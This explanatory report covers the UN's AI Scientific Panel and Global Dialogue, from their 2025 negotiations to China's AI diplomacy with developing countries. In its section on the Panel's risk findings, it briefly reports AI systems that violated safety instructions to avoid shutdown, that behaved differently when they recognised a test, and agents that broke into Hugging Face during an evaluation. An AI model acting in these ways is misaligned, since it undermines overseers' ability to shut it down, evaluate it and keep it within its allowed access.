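China negotiated through a joint position with the Group of 77, which Iraq's delegation presented on 14 March 2025 in the *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025). The bloc wanted government representatives to form the Panel's plenary and elect a bureau to run its work, while independent scientists staffed the working groups. It argued that this structure, which resembles the IPCC's, would balance political legitimacy and scientific credibility. It also wanted fellowships or training programmes to prepare experts from developing countries, and a Dialogue with a separate government track that could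 produce policy recommendations.

According to Oweke, Western governments opposed any channel through which states might influence the scientists. The two sides agreed more easily that the Panel should be independent of large technology companies, and that UN offices should provide administrative help but no advice on the content of reports.

The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, who ran the negotiations, first tried to give each side a committee. Their 19 March draft proposed 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General and 40 advisers elected by the Assembly, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. The timeline in the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* shows that delegations went through this draft five times in April and May.

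The revision of 15 May replaced the two committees with a single panel of 40 and added a "Plenary on AI", a body under the Assembly that would meet twice a year and comment on the Panel's work. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* explains that the plenary would also elect half of a 20-person committee that would appoint the Panel's members. The revision came close to the structure the Group of 77 and China had asked for, but it included a selection committee, which they had firmly rejected.

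The UN's next draft, *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) of 4 June, omitted both the plenary and the selection committee. From then on, the Secretary-General would propose a list of members and the Assembly would appoint them. Governments continued to bargain over the conditions.

| Text | Governments' nominations | Limit on members | Disclosure of interests | What governments would work out together |
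|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second revision, 4 June | Considered | None | Encouraged | A chapter on AI in the Compact review |
| Third revision, 24 June | Considered | Two per nationality | Required | A General Assembly resolution |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | Not mentioned | Two per affiliation | Required | A negotiated declaration |
| Final text, 26 August | Considered | Two per nationality or affiliation | Required | "Common understandings", reached through consultations |

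In June the Group of 77 and China said they could not support the second revision, according to *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), a commentary by the digital rights organisation Global Partners Digital (GPD). GPD had a different objection to the draft, that states would have too much control over appointments. The UN's third revision then expanded a brief mention of "capacity gaps" into a passage on computing and skills for developing countries, and added open-source software to the Dialogue's topics. These changes look like concessions to the developing countries, although the drafts do not record who requested each one.

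The two ambassadors, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), circulated the fourth revision on 17 July as the final draft. They placed it under a silence procedure, so it would stand unless a delegation objected by 1 p.m. the next day. The draft no longer mentioned nominations by governments or limited the number of members per nationality. Both provisions are in the resolution the Assembly adopted in August, so at least one delegation probably objected.

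The Group of 77 and China therefore did not get the governmental plenary, elected bureau, separate government track or fellowships they had sought. They had also asked for the Dialogue to stay in one place, but it alternates between two cities. They did win a formal role for governments' nominations and avoid a selection committee, and the final text covers capacity-building at some length. According to the UN's record, Iraq said when the Assembly adopted the text that the bloc's "considerable flexibility" should not be mistaken for a compromise on its core priorities. The European Union, which had put the Panel's scientific independence first, was more satisfied.

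Oweke calls the result a vague resolution that governments adopted out of political expediency. They could not agree on detailed operating rules, so they left the Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs to write them. That kept governments out of the Panel's internal work, but it also meant the Panel started without any published procedure for handling conflicts of interest or disagreements.

### The appointment vote of February 2026

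More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel's 40 places, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres sent the General Assembly a list of nominees, and on 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on it. The Assembly appointed all 40 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia and European states voted in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026).

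The remaining 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. Some delegations miss votes because they are absent, others prefer not to take sides, and a few lose their vote because they owe the UN two years of contributions. Not voting therefore can't be read as opposition. But only 61 per cent of members voted for the list, so support was less overwhelming than it appears from the 117 to 2 result.

The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The Panel has no power to regulate, so the objection makes more sense as a warning about what might follow, since a scientific finding that a type of AI is dangerous could strengthen later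 demands for UN rules. The United States had nevertheless let the resolution pass without a vote six months earlier.

China asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. The resolution calls for assessments of opportunities, risks and impacts, and mentions capacity-building as something the Panel's work should inform, but does not give it priority over the other subjects. China was asking the scientists to adopt a priority that it and the Group of 77 had promoted during the negotiations.

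Ukraine supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated. Its representative said this person had close links to Russian institutions and helped manage a leading state-owned bank, which raised concerns about a conflict of interest. The Panel's only Russian member is Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at the state-controlled Sberbank. Ukraine abstained because the Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so it could not oppose one person without withholding support from the other 39.

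China and the United States each have two members, the most that the resolution allows.

| Country | Member | Affiliation |
|---|---|---|
| China | Wang Jian | Founder of Alibaba's cloud-computing business and member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering |
| China | Song Haitao | Head of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute |
| United States | Vipin Kumar | Computer scientist at the University of Minnesota |
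| United States | Martha Palmer | Specialist in language and computing at the University of Colorado Boulder |

Germany also has two members, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists one member from each of 34 other countries. Seventeen members come from Group of 77 countries. With the two Chinese members, they make up almost half the Panel, although members are not supposed to represent governments. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

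The limit on nationality does little to restrict the influence of any one country's companies. Oweke counts four members who work mainly for large US technology firms. Kumar and Palmer both work at universities, so all four must hold other nationalities. The limit on affiliation caps each firm at two employees on the Panel, but several firms from the same country can each have one.

### The Panel's first report

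The Panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Its first full annual report is due in 2027. Bengio described the process to the Assembly on 19 June, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Members divided the subject into seven domains and formed a working group for each:

- The science of AI and where it is heading
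- Uses in research, health care, schools and farming
- Effects on jobs, productivity and development
- Security risks, along with effects on wider systems and the environment
- Democracy, human rights and the information people rely on
- Culture, personal autonomy and the safety of children
- How organisations and governments manage AI, and how reliable it is

Members joined the groups that suited their expertise, and anyone could attend another group's meetings or read its drafts. A smaller group with at least one volunteer from each domain made urgent editorial decisions.

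#### Who has the computing power

The Panel estimates that the United States holds 75 per cent of leading AI computing power and China holds 15 per cent, but this covers only the 500 largest known clusters. Companies and governments do not have to announce their clusters, so the shares could be wrong if one country conceals more of them than another.

China had 15 per cent of the measured computing power but about a third of the "notable" AI models that the Panel counted for 2025. Institutions in the United States produced 59 of these models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The two shares do not measure the same thing, since the count gives small and large models the same weight and depends on a judgement about which models are notable. Private companies produced 91 per cent of the notable models, so they make many of the decisions about safeguards and release that governments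 discuss at the UN.

The supply chain is also concentrated, with a single company holding at least 80 per cent of the world market at several stages. These companies include ASML of the Netherlands for the most advanced chipmaking machines and Nvidia of the United States for the design of AI chips. According to the Panel, countries that depend on foreign models and cloud services may gain access to AI while losing practical control over its standards and safeguards. The Panel therefore defines the AI divide as a gap in both access to AI and the capacity to influence how it develops.

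That finding supports part of the case that China and the Group of 77 make for capacity-building. But the Panel raises a concern about "open-weight" models, a remedy many developing countries favour. Anyone can download and adapt these models, so a country can keep its data at home and the supplier cannot cut off access. The supplier also cannot monitor how people use the model or stop them from removing its safeguards. The Panel describes this as a safety gap that needs attention as open models become more capable.

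#### What it found about risk

The Panel separates harms that have already occurred from dangers that could grow. Its examples of existing harms include sexual abuse images made with AI, the use of AI in cyberattacks, and chatbots that reinforce whatever a user believes. It links this reinforcement to severe mental health incidents, including deaths.

The Panel's main concern for the future is control over AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Researchers have no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and have recorded cases where they did not. In laboratory tests, some systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Some can also recognise a test and behave differently during it, which undermines the evaluations that companies and governments rely on. A study the Panel cites found that the length of software tasks agents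 can complete had been doubling every four to seven months.

Laboratory results do not show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. But further evidence came later in July, when OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Tanner and colleagues summarised a meeting at which one expert thought the breach made companies' limited disclosure of their internal risk controls more alarming.

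The Panel says governments face an "evidence dilemma". Studies of a technology's effects take months or years, and companies deploy new systems before the results arrive. Governments may act too late if they wait for proof, or restrict something harmless if they act early. Bengio suggested that governments weigh how bad each outcome would be, as they do with other uncertain risks.

#### Why it recommends no policies

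In June the Group of 77 and China asked the co-chairs whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". Bengio said it would not, to avoid politicising the Panel. He argued that the Dialogue was the place for countries to bring their values and choices to the evidence. India, a member of the Group of 77, supported a strict reading of the mandate and warned against turning the Panel into a forum for political negotiation or policy prescription.

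The report mostly keeps to this line, but it is not neutral about institutions. The Panel starts from the premise that the UN is "the foremost global forum on transboundary risks of this scale". Washington and Beijing disagree about whether this is true of AI, and it is one of the main points of contention between them. The Panel also writes that national safety institutes and a proposed Global Fund on AI "may help" to close the gaps it describes. It presents these as options, not recommendations, though a diplomat could easily quote the passage as support.

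### The dispute over the Panel's independence

A week after the Panel published its preliminary report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the Panel had not shown it was independent of industry or states. The researchers, from Umeå University in Sweden, do not oppose the Panel's existence, and Dignum belonged to the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

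Tucker and colleagues' most concrete complaint concerns money and private interests. The report names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose wealth comes from the technology sector. It does not give the amounts or conditions of the donations, or publish members' declarations of interest. Tucker and colleagues say this is not evidence of capture, but that outsiders cannot rule it out.

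Ressa had already described the Panel's safeguards to the Assembly in June, after the European Union asked about members' ties to technology companies. She said that members continually update their conflict-of-interest disclosures and raise any suspicions of undue influence with one another. The Panel also has confidentiality arrangements and strictly limits who can attend its meetings or see its documents.

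These measures may work well, but only people inside the Panel can tell. The World Health Organization discloses experts' interests before meetings and reports, and the European Medicines Agency maintains a searchable public database. Tucker and colleagues note that the IPCC, like the Panel, keeps declarations confidential, but it has a standing committee to review them. The Panel could therefore answer much of the criticism by setting up a review committee with power to exclude members from certain discussions, even if it published no individual declarations.

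Tucker and colleagues also object that the report presents a broad consensus and notes that no member is expected to endorse every point, but doesn't show where members disagreed. Bengio's account of the procedure answers part of this objection. Each member could refuse to sign off before publication, and the report would have recorded the refusal, but nobody refused. No single member could have blocked the text.

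Panel members can settle a dispute by weakening a sentence in the report long before they have to sign it. Ressa acknowledged this when she told governments that the report would be "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The report shows readers what almost everyone on the Panel could accept, but not how many members wanted a stronger warning or which findings some thought too strong.

The critics have less support for their claim that the report concentrates on frontier AI and catastrophic risk and treats existing inequalities thinly. Of the eight headings in its main evidence chapter, one covers the difficulty of measuring AI capabilities, another covers agents, and most of the others cover concentration, unequal access, development, information and human rights. Their narrower request that the Panel explain how it chose and ranked its topics is reasonable whatever the balance of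 topics.

They also ask how the Panel can rely on benchmark scores and other evidence from developers, or from groups close to them, when it warns that developers test their own systems. The Panel has few alternatives, since companies hold most of the data. It could still say how much confidence it places in each type of evidence, as climate scientists do.

Tucker and colleagues find it unclear whether governments will filter the Panel's reports. The resolution contains no approval stage, so governments have no formal way to do this. Informal influence could come through the staff who support the Panel. According to Oweke, governments did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to provide this support and preferred to draw on experts from across the UN system. Tucker and colleagues report that the Panel's secretariat is now in that office, which has its own policy aims.

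UN News (2026) reported that the office's head, Amandeep Gill, defended the report as shared scientific language for decision-makers and said that the realities it describes were "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". His office supports the Panel, so his endorsement does not settle whether the report is reliable.

### The Geneva session of July 2026

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, five days after the Panel's report appeared. Every UN member could attend. The co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, counted more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that at an event just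 after the meeting, they gave lower figures of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries. The later count may be more complete, or it may include people who registered or followed online. On either count, many countries that had been absent from earlier AI initiatives took part.

#### Capacity or safety first

UN organisers began consulting governments, companies, researchers and civil society in January. In their written submissions, governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. According to ITU, transparency, accountability, human oversight and AI's social and cultural effects also ranked high.

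The split partly reflects the groups' different roles. A finance or technology ministry in a poor country has to find computers and trained staff, while a safety researcher or consumer group does not. Most UN members are also developing countries, so a count of governments would tend to favour capacity. Putting capacity first is compatible with caring about safety, since a country needs trained evaluators to check a foreign model. The ranking still matters politically because only governments vote in the General Assembly. China's request to the Panel in February matched what governments as a group said they wanted.

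#### The Chinese and American statements

In the session on AI divides, Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, asked governments to uphold the UN as the "main channel" and to focus on capacity-building, according to People's Daily Online's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). He defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products independently, without being coerced into taking sides.

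China usually describes sovereignty as a state's right to regulate technology within its borders. Jia applied the principle to purchasing, where it protects governments that want to buy Chinese models or equipment despite American pressure. This also serves China's commercial interests. By the same logic, China should not press countries to avoid American products.

The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office. According to a participant's account in G20 Interfaith's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*, she said that widespread and responsible adoption of AI would bring large benefits and that governments could build public trust by using it themselves. She also wanted industry to be a "full partner" and help shape standards, because companies often understand AI's development better than governments do.

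Jia and Strickland disagreed about who should lead, but hardly about whether developing countries should use more AI. China wanted governments to work through the UN, while the United States wanted them to work closely with companies, in practice mostly American ones at the frontier. Strickland's presence also shows that Washington's objection in February did not amount to a boycott.

#### What the meeting produced

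Governments reached no agreement in Geneva. In their summary, the co-chairs identified recurring themes: closing AI divides, protecting human rights and children, and working with groups outside government. They highlighted calls for investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions. They also wrote of moving beyond access to AI towards the capacity to develop, shape and govern it, which closely follows the Panel's description of the divide. The Panel's evidence therefore appeared in the co-chairs' summary within weeks, although on a point most governments already favoured.

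The summary has no legal force, but governments can quote it. Some delegations later accused Russia of quoting it selectively in the draft that split the Assembly's Second Committee in November.

Another proposal from Geneva was a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing AI initiatives without creating a global regulator. According to Chatham House, Costa Rica suggested a minimum level of compatibility by 2027, with countries agreeing on shared terms, comparable risk categories and common formats for reporting incidents. This would help even if the larger powers remained divided, because a regulator in one country could then understand a safety report from another.

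Experts at the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarised had mixed views of Geneva. Several called it the first real chance for Global South governments to influence AI governance. Others thought the discussion was too abstract and could not see what would come next.

### New York in 2027 and the next Secretary-General

The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology. Its co-chairs will have to conduct the consultations on "common understandings". This is a harder task than the Geneva meeting had, because governments must agree on the wording of a common understanding, whereas a co-chair can summarise disagreement without anyone's consent.

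What happens after May is uncertain. Tanner and colleagues report the view that the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, while the Panel has a three-year remit. The resolution, however, provides for the Dialogue to meet annually and sets no final year, though it names venues only for 2026 and 2027. When the Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact at the session that opens in September 2027, it "may" consider and decide whether both bodies' terms of reference continue.

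A supporter could therefore argue that the Dialogue continues unless the Assembly ends it, while an opponent could argue that continuing it requires a new decision. The Panel's members have firmer terms, which run until 11 February 2029, but the review also covers their mandate. ITU reports that more than 500 of the submissions made before the Geneva meeting asked for the process to continue. If governments voted on the question, the 117 states that approved the Panel's members would be more than enough for a simple majority, provided they still supported the process.

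Guterres, who promoted both bodies, leaves office on 31 December 2026, and his successor as Secretary-General is not yet known. The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation, and any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a candidate. The Council had not agreed on a candidate by 4 December, with eight under consideration, according to Arab News' *UN still hasn’t agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). Massoud (2026) notes in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres’s successor?* that the UN Charter does not specify what happens if the Council fails to agree.

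The choice of the next Secretary-General matters to the Panel because the Secretary-General proposes its members and provides its staff. A successor could not abolish the Dialogue, which was established by a General Assembly resolution, but Chatham House warns that the Dialogue could lose priority. Neither body has a dedicated budget, so both depend on the Secretary-General's willingness to assign them staff and ask donors for money. If the Panel continues beyond its first term, the next Secretary-General will also draw up the list of 40 names for 2029, unless the Assembly changes the procedure.

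## How China builds support among developing countries

Governments put capacity-building first in their submissions to the Global Dialogue, and China has organised its AI diplomacy around that demand. It offers developing countries training, open-weight models, help with computing infrastructure and a larger voice in rule-making. In return, it wants them to back UN-centred governance and digital sovereignty. The main Chinese texts do not make this help conditional on that support, so the exchange depends on goodwill. But Lingua Sinica, a publication on Chinese-language media, points out that "friendship" generally carries political expectations in Communist Party diplomacy.

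### Five texts in three years

The series begins with the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which China launched that October at a forum for its infrastructure partners. China asked anyone supplying AI to another country to respect that country's sovereignty and "strictly abide by" its laws. It said every state, whatever its size or social system, has an equal right to develop and use AI, and it wanted the technology to be available on open-source terms. It also opposed "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures", which probably meant Western clubs and American chip controls. The Initiative promised no money, dates or projects. The United Nations circulated the text as document A/78/565, so delegates can cite it from UN records.

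China added a programme in September 2024, after the General Assembly adopted its resolution on capacity-building (A/RES/78/311). In *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide* (2024), its foreign minister, Wang Yi, announced ten actions covering infrastructure, industry, training, data and safety. They included an easily checked promise to hold ten workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025.

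Wang also proposed a Group of Friends, an informal circle of UN delegations interested in one subject. China and Zambia have chaired it since its launch that December. It cannot adopt rules, but it lets China gather diplomats between the Assembly's negotiations. According to China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation*, representatives of more than 80 other countries came to the first meeting, including the United States, the United Kingdom and France. Attendance therefore shows interest but doesn't prove loyalty to Beijing.

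The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), a 13-point plan from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, widened the offer to standards, energy and government use of AI. China now called the UN the "main channel" and backed the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue a month before the Assembly created them. The plan also proposed joint laboratories, cross-border open-source communities, and platforms for countries to recognise one another's safety assessments. Mutual recognition could spare a poor country the cost of testing every foreign model. Chinese companies would also benefit if more governments accepted tests done in China.

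In July 2026 China brought digital sovereignty into a UN forum on information technology security. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' announcement, *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026), presents digital sovereignty as a new principle that follows "cyber sovereignty", China's older claim that states should control the internet within their borders. The ministry's position paper itself, *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), claims that every country has the right to choose its own AI products and services, and adds, "No country should be forced to take sides." Jia Guide had made the same argument at the Global Dialogue two weeks earlier.

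The paper also gives governments a clearer lead than China did in 2023, when it encouraged "active involvement from multiple stakeholders". China now wanted those stakeholders to take part under "the leading role of the government", and warned against letting companies' governance replace that of states. It also asked for global safety standards and a global system to test the risks of large AI models. This request was more concrete than anything in its 2024 capacity-building resolution, though China did not propose who would run the tests.

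The fifth text, often called the Xiong'an Vision, has less authority than its name suggests because the people who issued it did not bind their governments. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) treats it as a Chinese policy document that promises Africa, Latin America and Asia fair access to frontier AI. The text that matches it by date and content, printed in full in Xinhua's *2026全球治理论坛（雄安）发布《论坛愿景文件》* (2026), is a statement by participants at a conference in the city of Xiong'an. Nearly 400 politicians, academics, business people and others attended the conference in October 2026, according to *Global Governance Forum concludes in Xiong'an New Area* (Hu, 2026).

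AI takes up one of the statement's ten points. The participants called the UN the core platform for AI governance and supported a shared open-source ecosystem and human control. They also wanted AI services to be easier to obtain, but promised no particular region access to frontier models. Digital sovereignty appears separately, under cybersecurity. A line comparing AI to a fine horse that should run fast and steadily comes word for word from a speech Xi Jinping gave in July. This suggests the Chinese hosts had a large part in drafting the statement. It adds little policy to the earlier texts, but China can present it as support from foreign experts.

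### The argument over sovereignty

China's best evidence is that 118 states belonged to none of the seven non-UN AI initiatives that the Advisory Body examined. Countries outside such initiatives are still bound by the standards, prices and export rules that members set. Fu (2026), in *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, warned that AI must not become a game for rich countries.

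Events in June 2026 strengthened this case. The US administration moved to block people outside the United States from Anthropic's most advanced models on national security grounds, and Anthropic suspended access to them worldwide. A ministry that had built a public service on one of those models would have lost the service because of a decision it had no part in. *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Reuters report on the episode.

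But exclusion from the clubs is an argument for wider membership, not for China's other aim of having governments lead and companies and civil society follow.

Human rights organisations and many Western governments fear that sovereignty language protects censorship and surveillance, and the wording of the texts gives them some grounds. A supplier that obeys local law everywhere will also obey a law that requires it to block criticism or hand over users' data. China's 2023 Initiative opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' "social systems and social order", a phrase that a government could apply to a foreign chatbot that answers questions about its political opposition. None of the five texts uses the term "human rights", although China accepted it in its own UN resolution.

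The principle can also serve better purposes. The European Union requires foreign companies to follow its law and uses that power to protect privacy. China's texts also call for privacy, data security and safeguards against discrimination. The main problem arises when a government itself misuses AI. If each state chooses its own path, citizens and other states have no standard to appeal to unless a second rule limits what governments may do, as the human rights clause in the US-led resolution of 2024 does.

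### Training and projects so far

Officials from nearly 40 countries attended the first workshop on AI capacity building, in Shanghai in 2024. The second, in Beijing in May 2025, brought together 37 representatives from 35 developing countries (Zhao, 2025, *Foreign officials commend China's leadership in AI capacity-building*). *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a Fudan University study, records 38 participants from 21 countries at the third, in Shanghai in October 2025. Ahmed Saleh, an Egyptian foreign ministry official, called the pace of the workshops "remarkably fast" (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2025, *Workshop on AI capacity building held in Shanghai*).

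The pace then slowed. In May 2026, four months after the deadline for ten workshops and seminars, Fu still counted three workshops, with nearly 200 representatives attending in total. China may have held more, because other ministries run their own courses. For example, the science ministry trained 21 people from 12 countries in April 2026, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *CGAIG Supported the Successful Hosting of the International Training Program* (2026). But that course came after the deadline, and Fu did not claim that China had reached ten.

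Two months later, China made larger promises. Xi (2026) set a five-year term for them in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*.

| Promise | Deadline | Delivery so far |
|---|---|---|
| Ten workshops and seminars | End of 2025 | Three workshops in Fu's count of May 2026 |
| 5,000 training places | July 2031 | Too early to judge |
| MAZU, a weather-warning system that uses AI, in 30 countries | July 2031 | Seven countries by April 2026 |
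| AI application centres with six regional groupings | July 2031 | A published plan for one, with the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation |

To fill 5,000 places, China would have to train 1,000 people a year for five years, which would take about 26 courses a year the size of the third workshop. The Group of 77's roughly 130 members would receive an average of fewer than 40 places each. The value of a place also depends on the length of the course. The third workshop lasted six days, and Yao argues that cooperation should move beyond equipment sales and short-term training to lasting local skills and institutions.

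Whether the MAZU promise commits China to anything new depends on what counts as use. Yao reports that in April 2026 more than 40 countries could already access the system through the cloud, while seven, including Pakistan and the Solomon Islands, had it installed. If cloud access counts, China had met the target before Xi announced it. The Chinese version of his speech suggests a stricter meaning, that the system will be put into operation in each country.

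Chinese companies provide much of the infrastructure. Yao's examples include Tencent's plan to invest more than $150 million in Saudi Arabia, a second Alibaba data centre in Dubai, TikTok servers in Thailand and a Cambodian government cloud that uses Huawei technology. These are mostly commercial investments, and Yao does not separate gifts and loans from ordinary sales, so we cannot calculate from this list how much China has spent on aid. Companies also promise training on a larger scale than the UN workshops. Huawei, for example, has agreed to train 20,000 young people in Peru.

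None of the data centres and cloud projects in Yao's account of Chinese practice is in Africa. Yet most African countries lack computing power, as Moses Jeres of Zambia's UN mission said at a Chinese briefing in July 2026 (China Daily, 2026). Jeres welcomed the commitments on computing that China had made in Shanghai. Zambia has chaired the Group of Friends with China since it began, so it will be worth watching whether Zambia thinks those commitments lead to actual machines.

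### Open models as diplomacy

Participants at the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarised suggested that China had built more capacity abroad through open model releases than through diplomatic commitments. Download figures support this view. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's during 2026. Lambert and Brand (2026), who track about 1,500 open language models, found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead. Hugging Face (2026) reported that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on its platform over a year.

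Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a model, because one company's automated systems may download it thousands of times. They also don't show how much of the use is in developing countries. Derivatives, the adapted versions that other developers publish, are better evidence that people build on a model. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives for Qwen. Hugging Face counted 151,448 on its own platform, compared with 82,506 for Google, according to Constellation Research. Alibaba's total may include versions on other platforms.

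Yao names several national projects that depend on Chinese open models. A team in Uganda adapted Qwen to 31 Ugandan languages for use in health care, schools and public offices. Singapore's national AI programme replaced Meta's Llama with Qwen in its model for Southeast Asian languages. The new version runs on consumer-grade devices, which partly addresses the Zambian complaint about computing power. Teams in Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates have also built on Chinese open models.

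DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models are also open, runs a popular chatbot. Microsoft estimated that the chatbot's market share outside China was highest in Belarus (56 per cent), Cuba (49) and Russia (43). Its share in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger was between 11 and 14 per cent, according to AM 590 The Answer's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says*. Heise's *Microsoft warns of China's dominance in emerging markets* gives 18 per cent for Ethiopia and 17 for Zimbabwe, so the African estimates are rough. Microsoft sells competing products, so it has an interest in drawing attention to Chinese gains.

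Government aid explains little of this pattern. American AI services face restrictions in Belarus, Cuba and Russia, and DeepSeek is often the default chatbot on Chinese phones. Microsoft (2026) attributes the growth in Africa partly to promotion and to partnerships with companies such as Huawei.

Open models are the most widely used part of China's offer, but they are also the hardest to exchange for votes. China can reward a friendly government with a training place or a data centre, but once Alibaba publishes a model, supporters and opponents of China can download it on the same terms. The diplomatic value of open models lies more in China's reputation and in the number of engineers who learn to work with Chinese systems.

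### The draft export controls of October 2026

China has also begun to limit what it shares. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and further open-source exports would need only a simplified licence. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

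The exemption protects the models that Uganda and Singapore have already adapted. Future releases are less certain, because even a simplified licence gives officials a chance to delay or refuse them. Participants at the meeting described by Tanner and colleagues had already noticed Chinese companies moving under commercial pressure towards "hybrid" openness, with staged releases.

The rules would affect infrastructure more. They cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A government could keep renting access to a restricted Chinese model hosted in China, but a Chinese company would need permission to install that model in the government's own data centre. If officials used the controls widely, they would push partner countries to rely on models hosted in China, which is the kind of dependence that digital sovereignty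 is supposed to prevent.

China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable under the draft controls and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse. American officials also defend their chip controls on security grounds. In 2023 China opposed "creating barriers" in the AI supply chain, but its 2025 Action Plan called only for the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology. The draft controls are compatible with that plan if Beijing decides what is sensitive.

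### Whether the offer wins votes

No contested AI resolution sponsored by China has come to a recorded vote, since the General Assembly adopted China's 2024 text by consensus. The closest substitute for such a vote is the Russian draft of November 2026, which China supported. The draft endorsed digital sovereignty and a central role for the UN. Membership of Pax Silica, an American supply-chain partnership, is a weaker comparison because a country can join it and still favour the UN.

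| Country | Link to China's offer | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | Sent an official to the third workshop | Voted for the Russian draft |
| Brazil | Sent officials to a Shanghai workshop; a Chinese-owned company uses Chinese AI on its power grid | Voted for the Russian draft |
| Belarus | DeepSeek has about 56 per cent of the market | Co-sponsored the Russian draft |
| India | Develops its own models and language data | Voted for the Russian draft |
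| Zambia | Co-chairs the Group of Friends | Abstained on the Russian draft |
| Kazakhstan | Sent officials to a Shanghai workshop | Joined Pax Silica in June 2026 |
| Singapore | Built its national language model on Qwen | Helped found Pax Silica |

CGTN (2025) reports that Brazil and Kazakhstan attended the workshop. ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) describes Singapore as a founder.

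These seven countries were picked because their positions are known, so they cannot establish a pattern, and the cases that seem to fit one have other explanations. Belarus is Russia's closest ally. Brazil's president has repeatedly criticised large technology companies' hold on AI, so his government might have voted the same way without any Chinese training. India supported the draft even though it is building its own AI programme and has long been a rival of China. Among the countries that do not fit, Zambia has the closest institutional tie to China's programme, but it abstained, which suggests that the tie did not decide its vote.

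Reverse causation is also possible, because governments that already want the UN to lead on AI are more likely to accept an invitation to a Chinese workshop. A link between training and votes could therefore appear even if the training changed no one's mind. A better test would follow the same countries before and after they received help and compare them with similar countries that received none. Published accounts of the November vote name only some of the countries on each side, so even a simple comparison across all UN members is not yet possible.

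The totals show a limit to China's influence. Wang counted 143 co-sponsors for the 2024 capacity-building resolution, but only 79 states voted for the Russian draft, so at least 64 of the co-sponsors did not. Many of the 64 were probably Western states, and others may have disliked the Russian sponsorship. Still, governments that supported a Chinese text on training did not necessarily support the next text on sovereignty.

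China may gain more while a UN text is being negotiated than when it is put to a vote. Its workshops and the Group of Friends bring together the officials who negotiate these texts, many of which pass by consensus. Voting records would not show whether China's influence kept a phrase in a draft or discouraged a country from objecting.

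## The World AI Cooperation Organization

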